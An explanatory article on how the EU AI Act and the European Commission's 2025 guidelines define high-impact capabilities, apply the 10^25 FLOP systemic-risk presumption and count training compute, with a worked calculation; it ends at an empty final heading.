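# How European Commission guidance interprets high-impact capabilities and the 10^25 FLOP presumption in the AI Act

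## What the AI Act says about systemic risk and the 10^25 FLOP line

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as sorting job applicants or scoring credit. Chapter V covers the large models that can write, code and answer questions, and on which other companies build such systems and other products. Every provider of such a model must document it and publish some information about it. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, because the legislators thought those models could cause harm across the whole EU market.

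The law therefore needs a way to identify the most capable models. Its test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". These are hard to measure, so the legislators added a presumption that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published guidelines on how it interprets the test and the presumption. That same month, independent experts finished a voluntary code of practice for the companies concerned, but neither document can change the wording of the Act.

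### The definitions

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current definitions. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the provider releases the model, but it excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

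Article 51, including its 10^25 FLOP line, applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained specifically to play chess or video games, using 10^24 FLOP. If that is all the model does well, it is not general-purpose, and it would fall outside Article 51 even if it were trained using 10^26 FLOP.

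For this lower boundary, the Commission uses a rough marker: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, plus the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. There are exceptions both for models that meet the marker and for models that don't. Its compute figure is a hundredth of the systemic-risk line and has a different legal footing, because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines, while the 10^25 figure is in the Act.

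Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which computers store as an integer scaled by an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not operations per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips running continuously at that rate would take just under twelve days.

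Under Article 3(64), a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities "match or exceed" those "recorded" in "the most advanced" models. This is a comparison with other models, so the standard rises as the best models improve, and the Commission also reads it this way. The definition lists no abilities and sets no test score, and the legislators did not specify who records the capabilities or with which tests. Article 51 adds only that the evaluation should rest on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

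For a risk to be systemic under Article 3(65), it must arise specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. The effect on the market can come from the models' reach. It can also come from harm to society as a whole, or to people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights, whether the harm has already happened or is reasonably foreseeable.

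Tying systemic risk to high-impact capabilities narrows the term considerably. It is hard, for example, to call widespread bad medical advice a risk specific to the most advanced models, because a mediocre model with many users can also give a lot of it. For providers, the link means that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present systemic risk under this definition.

### Two routes into the class

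Article 51(1) of the AI Act sets out two ways a model can become a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (European Commission, AI Act Explorer, *Article 51*).

One way a model can be classified as posing systemic risk is by having high-impact capabilities. This classification requires no official decision, and the European Commission counts the provider's extra duties from the moment the model meets the condition.

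The other route is designation, a decision by the Commission that a particular model belongs in the class. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. It must find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. The list in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy, begins with:

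- the number of parameters in the model
- the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens
- the amount of training compute, or substitutes for it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- the model's input and output modalities, such as text

Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access.

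Designation covers models that the compute line would miss. Better data or algorithms might produce a very capable model with less than 10^25 FLOP, or a model with unremarkable capabilities might become widely used in European software. The Act is less clear about the second case. Article 51(1) allows designation for an equivalent *impact*, while Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact *capabilities*. Recital 111 favours the wider view, treating significant impact through reach as an alternative to high capability. But judges use recitals, the explanatory preamble to an EU law, to interpret its articles, not to override them. A designation based on user numbers alone would therefore probably be the easiest kind to challenge.

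### What the presumption does

Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

A legal presumption lets a fact that is easy to establish stand in for one that is hard to establish. Here, the amount of training compute stands in for how the model compares with the best in the world. The European Commission can therefore treat a model above the 10^25 FLOP line as a model with systemic risk without running any benchmarks. The presumption is *rebuttable*, meaning that it holds until someone displaces it with evidence, and the Commission places the burden of producing that evidence on the provider.

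*Article 52* of the AI Act lets providers contest a model's systemic-risk classification. A provider whose model meets the condition on high-impact capabilities must notify the European Commission within two weeks. With the notification, it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", the model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the legislators expected few of these arguments to succeed.

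A model under the line is not presumed to lack high-impact capabilities. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and it matched the best models available, it would still have high-impact capabilities and so belong in the class of models with systemic risk. But someone would have to show this by evaluating the model.

| | Model has high-impact capabilities | Model lacks them |
|---|---|---|
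| More than 10^25 FLOP | In the class | In the class until the Commission accepts the provider's rebuttal |
| 10^25 FLOP or less | In the class, but without a presumption to prove it | Outside the class, unless the Commission designates it |

The recitals give the reasons for choosing compute. Recital 111 calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", judged by the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It also says that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only after its release. Compute is available much earlier. *Recital 112*, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. A provider can therefore know before training ends that a model will cross the line.

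The total covers more than the main training run. Under Recital 111, it includes compute used in every activity intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (using AI to produce training material) and fine-tuning.

The AI Act treats 10^25 FLOP as an adjustable starting point, not a natural boundary between safe and dangerous models. Recital 111 refers to an "initial threshold" that should change with algorithms and hardware, and Article 51(3) makes the Commission responsible for amending it. By May 2026, the Commission's web overview *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

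Both recitals refer to a presumption that the model is one *with systemic risk*, whereas Article 51(2) presumes only that it has *high-impact capabilities*. This difference does not affect classification, because a model with high-impact capabilities is classified as one with systemic risk anyway. It matters more for a rebuttal. A provider might argue that its model is not among the most advanced, or that it is among them but still presents no systemic risk, and the Commission assesses these two arguments differently.

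### What a provider has at stake

All providers of general-purpose models have duties under Article 53. They must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
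- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use
- track, document and report serious incidents, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

Open-source providers also lose two exemptions when their model is classified as having systemic risk. Without that classification, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights and certain other information public, is exempt from the documentation duties. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not need an authorised representative there.

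Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, and the Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. A provider also risks a fine if it supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

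That ceiling is the same for every provider of general-purpose models, whether or not its models are classified as posing systemic risk. Providers above the line have more duties they could breach. Some companies may worry more about the European Commission's power to request changes to a model or its recall from the market.

### Who does what

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Act. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through the AI Office. Article 3(47) defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and the Act's references to it mean the Commission.

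The Commission also writes the guidelines on applying the Act in practice, as Article 96(1) requires. For the July 2025 guidelines, it held a public consultation and took advice from a pool of experts at its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. It showed an earlier version to the member states on 30 June 2025.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission received it from them on 10 July 2025, according to the notice *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission and the member states later confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. The Commission says that the guidelines clarify who must comply and the Code clarifies what they have to do.

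The European Commission accepts that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It says it will still base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider that reads Article 51 differently can therefore challenge the Commission's reading in court, though it would probably have to wait for an enforcement decision first. The Court can also cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

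### The 2026 amendments and the calendar

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Among other changes, it postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, but not the rules for general-purpose models. The regulation's list of amendments goes straight from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6), and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52. The definitions in Article 3(63) to 3(65) and the duties in Article 55 are also unchanged.

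The nearest change is in Article 56(6), on codes of practice, where the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The 2025 guidelines still describe that power.

The starting dates for general-purpose models survived as well. In the amended text, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, Chapter V still applies from 2 August 2025, with a separate, later start for fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the later dates for enforcement and for older models. The main dates are:

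- **1 August 2024:** the AI Act enters into force.
- **22 April to 22 May 2025:** the Commission consults the public on the guidelines.
- **10 July 2025:** the Commission receives the Code of Practice from the independent experts.
- **18 July 2025:** the Commission publishes the guidelines.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, and the Commission can start taking classification decisions under Article 52.
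- **27 July 2026:** the Digital Omnibus enters into force.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines.
- **2 August 2027:** providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date.

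## How the Commission reads "high-impact capabilities"

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models. The Commission interprets that phrase in section 2.3 of its guidelines, at paragraph 38, among the rules for providers that contest their classification. The section's opening paragraphs, 25 to 29, mostly restate the Act's definition of systemic risk, the two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk, and the compute presumption.

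### A standard that moves with the field

In that paragraph, the European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". It reads the Act as referring to a level that will change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". A model that would have led the field in 2024 could therefore lack high-impact capabilities if its developer first released it in 2026.

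The word "amongst" makes the test a little easier to meet than the Act's wording might suggest. "Match or exceed" could mean matching the single best model, but the Commission refers to a leading group. It does not say how large the group is or how far behind the leader a member may be. Suppose three companies release models in spring that solve 90% of the problems in a demanding test, and a fourth releases one in autumn that solves 80%. Paragraph 38 gives no way to decide whether the fourth model belongs to the group.

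It is also unclear which models set the standard. AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, but Article 3(63) excludes pre-release research models, so these probably do not raise the standard for other companies.

The mention of evolving risks is odd, because Article 3(64) concerns only capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A the European Commission published in March 2025, probably explains it. The Commission expects the class to change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". For instance, if banks learned to block some kind of AI-assisted fraud, a model that could commit it might no longer pose much risk. This is sensible policy, but it fits the Act's definition of systemic risk better than its definition of high-impact capabilities. The Commission has not explained how it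 would raise the level to account for such adaptation.

Because the standard moves, it is also unclear what happens to a model that enters the class and then falls behind. If the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4), its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Section 2.3 has no such procedure for a model that entered by meeting the capability condition. The Commission says in its AI Act Service Desk FAQ that it may consider new information that a provider sends after the notification. That might allow such a model to leave the class, although the FAQ answer is about contesting the original classification.

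### What compute is for

According to paragraph 28, the Commission is supposed to specify the tools for evaluating capabilities through delegated acts, which are binding measures that supplement or amend a law. The presumption in Article 51(2) applies whether or not the Commission does so. The Commission's reason is that cumulative training compute is "a relevant metric for identifying high-impact capabilities".

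Compute is evidence that starts the process, but the legal test is still the comparison with the most advanced models. The 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute in much the same way, as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny.

The Commission sometimes blurs the distinction between the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities. In its General FAQ on the guidelines, it labels the first route into the class the "Compute threshold condition", then describes it as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

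The European Commission has given two different accounts of what 10^25 FLOP stands for. In its March 2025 answers, it says that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that it may update the figure so that it "continues to single out" those models. It says that a handful of companies develop such models, but doesn't name the models. Citing the research group Epoch AI, it says that training a model at this scale costs tens of millions of euros. In the Service Desk FAQ, as it stood in April 2026, the Commission says instead that this much compute "indicates that the model could significantly impact the Union market", through its reach or through harm to health, safety or society.

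If the 10^25 FLOP figure marks the frontier, it goes out of date as training runs grow. But a model above the figure may affect the EU market just as much two years later, even when a dozen others have overtaken it, so the figure could remain relevant if it marks that power instead. Paragraph 38 and Article 3(64) both fit the frontier reading, and the market reading looks like a loose paraphrase of the definition of systemic risk. Still, the Commission may rely on the market reading when a provider argues that its model is merely out of date.

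Measuring capability directly would avoid some of this trouble. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) proposed a way to do this for the Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. An evaluator runs models on a set of existing benchmarks in areas such as science questions, mathematics and programming. The evaluator then weights each benchmark using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores accounting for most of the variation between models. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reaches the threshold set by a reference model. The worked example used four benchmarks and more than 30 models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. If a model does badly on individual benchmarks, the evaluator can skip the rest to save effort.

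This method suits a standard that changes over time, because the enforcement authority can raise it by choosing a newer reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. But someone still has to choose the reference model, a choice that paragraph 38 leaves open. Providers would also have a reason to make their models score badly, so the study includes countermeasures. And an evaluator can't test a model before it is trained, whereas the developer can estimate its compute in advance. The study does not represent the Commission's position, although the Joint Research Centre (2025) expects it and five companion studies to inform policy under the Act.

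### Above the line but behind the frontier

The definition of high-impact capabilities shifts as the most advanced models improve, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, reports that the training compute of notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute grows roughly a hundredfold in three years, and many models would soon reach a threshold that only the leading ones could reach at first. That pace may not last, but older models above the threshold stay above it. Erben and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The presumption covers a model of that size however many newer ones surpass it.

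They conclude that the current threshold would capture too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They would rather use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Erben and colleagues also describe a reason to lower the threshold, which is that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. This reasoning assumes that the regulator wants to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, but the Commission rejects a fixed level in paragraph 38. If the standard rises with the most capable models, greater efficiency calls for a lower threshold only when it lets a developer match those models with unusually little compute.

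As long as the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, less capable models that cross it have to be excluded through rebuttal. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold but is no longer among the most capable must notify the Commission and then present evidence, such as benchmark results, that the presumption is wrong. The Act allows this only "exceptionally", and the Commission writes in paragraph 33 that models meeting the threshold typically present systemic risks. If more ordinary models cross the threshold, rebuttal could become the norm. Some providers may also decide that a rebuttal is not worth the effort and accept the duties, in which case the systemic-risk category would increasingly include models that do not meet the Act's definition.

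### At the frontier but below the line

A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold but may still match the best models available. Under paragraph 27, its provider has the extra duties from the moment the model reaches that level of capability, even if that is after release. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a later update could move a less capable model into the systemic-risk class.

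The Commission may not hear about it, though. Article 52(1) of the Act attaches the duty to notify to the condition on high-impact capabilities, whatever the compute. In paragraph 30 of the guidelines, the European Commission attaches it to something narrower, a "requirement leading to the presumption" of such capabilities. According to footnotes 6 and 7, only two such requirements exist at present:

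- The model meets or will meet the compute threshold. (Footnote 6 cites Article 52(1) for this, evidently a slip for Article 51(2).)
- The model results from modifying another one that has high-impact capabilities, and the modification itself uses enough compute.

If the developer built the 8 × 10^24 model from scratch, neither applies. In paragraph 31, the Commission asks providers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, but not to monitor how their model compares with the best models.

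The European Commission goes further in its Service Desk FAQ, which says that providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP "are not expected to notify" or to meet the safety and security obligations unless the Commission has designated their model. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 27, under which the duties already exist. The FAQ's position is understandable in practice, because a provider can count its own FLOP but can't easily tell whether its model is "amongst the most advanced" when the Commission has not said how large that group is. The drawback is that compute has in effect become the test for models below the threshold. A provider that followed the FAQ would also have a good defence against a fine for the period before designation, because the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements.

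The Commission's main remedy is designation under Article 52(4), where compute is only one of the Annex XIII criteria. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive", which could matter for models that run AI agents. The extra duties then begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

Article 52(1), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives the Commission a second power to designate, which covers a model presenting systemic risks that it becomes aware of without having been notified. On its face, this includes the 8 × 10^24 FLOP model. But in paragraph 45, the European Commission describes this power as for use against providers that broke the duty to notify. The provider may then be fined, and its duties date back to when the model first met the capability condition. It would be awkward for the Commission to use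 this power against a provider that had no duty to notify under the Commission's own footnotes.

A delegated act could close the gap for future models. Footnote 6 describes the position only "in the absence of a delegated act", so if the Commission adopted a capability benchmark as a further ground for the presumption, providers would have to notify it of models that met the benchmark. Such an act does not seem imminent. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) cites an internal document showing that the Commission had de-prioritised several implementing rules for the year, including the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. The Commission can still designate models using Annex XIII as it stands, but without those criteria providers have less idea of when it would.

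It would also need to identify the model. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, to catch providers that under-report it. The same check would also identify a model that really was that efficient.

### The 10^23 FLOP marker

The Commission calls its 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models an "indicative criterion", and this threshold has quite different effects from the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

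| | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it | The Commission, in its guidelines | The legislators, in Article 51(2) |
| What exceeding it indicates | The model is general-purpose, if it also generates language, or images or video from text | A general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities |
| How an exception takes effect | Directly, if the model is too narrow to be general-purpose | Only when the Commission accepts the provider's rebuttal |
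| How the Commission can change it | By revising the guidelines | By a delegated act |

A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP generates text and exceeds the marker, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. Its provider can rely on this exception for narrow models without a decision from the Commission.

In paragraphs 13 to 16 of its guidance, the European Commission explains why it uses training compute to identify general-purpose AI models. The definition in Article 3(63) contains no criteria that a company could check, and the Commission thought it infeasible to list exactly which capabilities and tasks make a model general, because models and their uses vary so much. It wanted conditions that are "simple to check" because many companies have to ask whether they are providers of such models. Compute also reflects both a model's size and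 the amount of its training data, since the number of operations is typically proportional to their product, so one threshold can replace separate thresholds for each.

The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and says in a footnote that it may consider benchmarks in future. Its argument that compute is simple to use is stronger at 10^23 FLOP than at 10^25, because a small company may struggle to test its model on a wide range of tasks, while a developer that spends tens of millions of euros on training will almost certainly run benchmarks anyway. At 10^25 FLOP, the better argument for compute is that the figure is available early.

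The European Commission raised the lower figure during drafting. The consultation draft gave 10^22 FLOP as its example, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text. The Commission says it raised the value because its low-compute reference models turned out to be research projects by academic groups and non-profits, which were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

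The final figure approximates the compute developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The parameter count comes from recital 98, under which models of at least that size, trained on a lot of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as general. The figure matches the recital only loosely. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the eight reference models in the guidelines' annex, which used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model that used the least is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. It seems to satisfy the recital easily but falls below the final figure. The model that used the most has only one billion parameters, but its developer trained it for far longer.

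Lawyers' reactions were mixed. The legal blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that exceptions in both directions depend on "significant generality", which the Commission leaves undefined. The post says the vagueness is probably deliberate, to allow for new technology, but that companies must still assess their models' capabilities closely. This makes the approach less simple than the Commission intended, though mainly for models near the marker or with a narrow purpose. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls FLOP a "controversial metric" for deciding who has which duties.

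In *GPAI Consultation*, its reply to the Commission, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe argues that compute is not the best measure. Annex XIII already uses several criteria to identify models with systemic risk, and the institute argues that the test for general-purpose models should do the same. It also cites OpenAI's o4-mini, a capable model that reportedly has only about eight billion parameters. That example is weak, because a developer can train a small model with a great deal of compute, as the annex's one-billion-parameter model shows. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* offers a fuller alternative, which is to score a model's abilities in broad cognitive domains, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, and combine the scores into one measure of generality. This is closer to the wording of Article 3(63), but every company unsure whether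 its model is general-purpose would have to run the tests.

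## How training compute is counted

Providers have to work out for themselves whether a model has crossed either compute threshold. The European Commission explains how in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines (paragraphs 117 to 144).

The Commission's guidance uses "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^23 FLOP marker, it means only the operations that directly help update the model's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it means *cumulative* training compute, a wider total. The main text refers readers to paragraphs 115 and 116 for these definitions, but they are in paragraphs 118 and 119.

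### What a provider must count

Recital 111 of the Act gives only examples of what to count. The European Commission thinks a complete list is infeasible because training techniques vary widely and change quickly. As a general rule, it says providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Compute used to directly update the parameters always counts, whether in the main training run or in fine-tuning.

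A provider counts the compute it spends generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. This includes every forward pass, meaning every time a model processes an input to produce an output, even for data the provider later discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

This rule probably also covers much of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than training on them. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the external study for the Joint Research Centre, gives the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 540 times the 10^11 FLOP used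 to train on it, so counting only parameter updates would have missed nearly all of the compute.

The other rule covers models built from existing weights. A developer that merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a new model from an old one's weights, adds the compute used to train those weights to the new model's total. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, even though merging does not increase capabilities in proportion.

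### What a provider may leave out

Paragraph 122 lists compute that providers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing)
- research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as failed experiments whose results the developer discards
- training the parent models used in distillation, a technique in which a large model's outputs teach another model
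- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputing activations, which are intermediate results that a chip deletes to save memory and then calculates again

The European Commission gives reasons for the first three exclusions. Public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, diagnostic work does not improve the model, and failed experiments only teach the researchers something. It gives no reasons for the other exclusions. Excluding recomputation is easy to justify because recomputation produces nothing new. For auxiliary models, the Commission may have shared the view of Erben and colleagues that it is exceptionally difficult to work out how much of the compute used for an auxiliary model improves the main model's performance.

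The exception for public data gives providers an incentive to publish the synthetic data they trained on, because doing so can lower their compute count. The Commission does not say by what date the data must be public, or whether data behind a registration form would qualify.

The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" may also cause problems. If an AI agent runs the experiments and adjusts the training recipe by itself, no human has learnt anything, so the exception does not literally apply.

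### The two formulas

Providers may use any method of estimation. The European Commission describes two, the first of which starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

- **C** is the training compute in FLOP.
- **N** is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) or other chips.
- **L** is how long the provider uses them, in seconds.
- **H** is the peak theoretical performance of each chip, in FLOP per second.
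- **U** is the average utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips actually achieve.

One of the annex's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* wrongly describes training compute as operations "per second".

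The second formula starts from the model's design. In general, the provider multiplies the number of full passes made in training by the number of operations in each pass. For some large language models, this simplifies to:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

- **P** is the total number of parameters.
- **D** is the total number of training tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As Erben and colleagues explain, a forward pass takes roughly two. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding four. Repeated data counts every time, so one of the annex's models, trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, has a D of about 10 trillion.

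The short formula works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. One such model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them on each token, and train on 10 trillion tokens. Counting all its parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, while counting only the active ones gives 3 × 10^24, well below it.

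The smaller figure is much closer to the number of operations the chips perform, so it is the right one under the general method. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, defined P as the parameters active in each forward pass, which gives the smaller figure. In the final text, the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters but limits the formula to "some dense" models, so providers of mixture-of-experts models have to work out their own version.

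A puzzling footnote to the formula says that a model is "large" enough for the shortcut if its parameters significantly outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in its input context. For a context of a million tokens, one twelfth is about 83,000, and any modern language model has far more parameters than that. The Commission probably meant some other measure of size, such as the width of the model's layers. In practice, the shortcut gives results close to those of a detailed calculation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They recommend more detailed formulas if developers start training mainly on very long texts.

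All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Developers often store numbers in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32, because each halving typically lets a chip do twice as many operations per second. Ignoring precision is reasonable, since models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 32 and 16 bits. But a provider that uses the hardware formula needs the value of H for the precision it trained in. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits and roughly double that at 8 bits, so a company that trained in 8 bits but used the 16-bit figure would report about half its compute.

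The hardware formula counts everything the chips do, so a provider has to work out how to subtract the items it may leave out. The design formula separates each stage of training, but a regulator can check it only with details of the model and data that companies prefer to keep secret. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

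### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation, would need about 28 days for this. So far, the model is just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The company also used an older model of the same size to write 0.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, of which it kept the best fifth for the training set. It has not published the data, so all 0.5 trillion tokens count. Writing them took only forward passes, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 6:

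2 × (200 × 10^9) × (0.5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training add another 4 × 10^23.

| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| Post-training | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | **1.02 × 10^25** |

The total is 2% above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the presumption applies and the company must notify the Commission. If the company had published the synthetic data, the total would have been exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption would not have applied because the Act requires more than 10^25.

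No company can measure its compute this precisely. The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions, method and uncertainty. In this example, the margin runs from about 0.71 × 10^25 to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, so the true figure could easily be below the 10^25 threshold.

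The duty to notify depends on the estimate, not on either end of the range, so the company has to notify even though its true total may be below the threshold. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify, even if training its model actually took 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

Read literally, the margin would even let the first company report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because its best figure of 1.02 × 10^25 is within 30% of that. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant this. It says the margin exists because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for instance before training has finished. That difficulty doesn't justify reporting a number the provider believes is too low.

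### One model over its whole lifecycle

Training compute is counted per model, so the total depends on where one model ends and another begins. Developers frequently release new versions and may compress, merge or retrain old ones. The European Commission acknowledges in paragraph 23 that this makes it hard to distinguish one model from another, so it interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and includes everything the provider later develops from it, before or after release.

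A provider keeps one set of documentation per model, updates it, and assesses systemic risk continuously instead of starting again with each version. It also has to keep a running total of the compute. If a company releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it, the model crosses the threshold at that point.

Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance the model "prior to deployment", which is an awkward fit for counting training done after the first release. The Commission could answer that this extra training happens before the updated version is deployed. A provider could argue instead that only compute used up to the day of the first release counts.

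Under the AI Office's April 2025 proposal, a provider's own modification could instead create a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. The final rule is simpler, and it stops a provider from splitting a large training effort into several "new" models. But it leaves open how to count compute when a model branches. For example, a company might turn one pre-trained model into a chatbot, a coding assistant and a medical adviser, using 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each. All three are the same model under paragraph 23, but the Commission does not say whether the company should add up the compute for the three branches or count only the compute behind each version.

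### When someone else modifies the model

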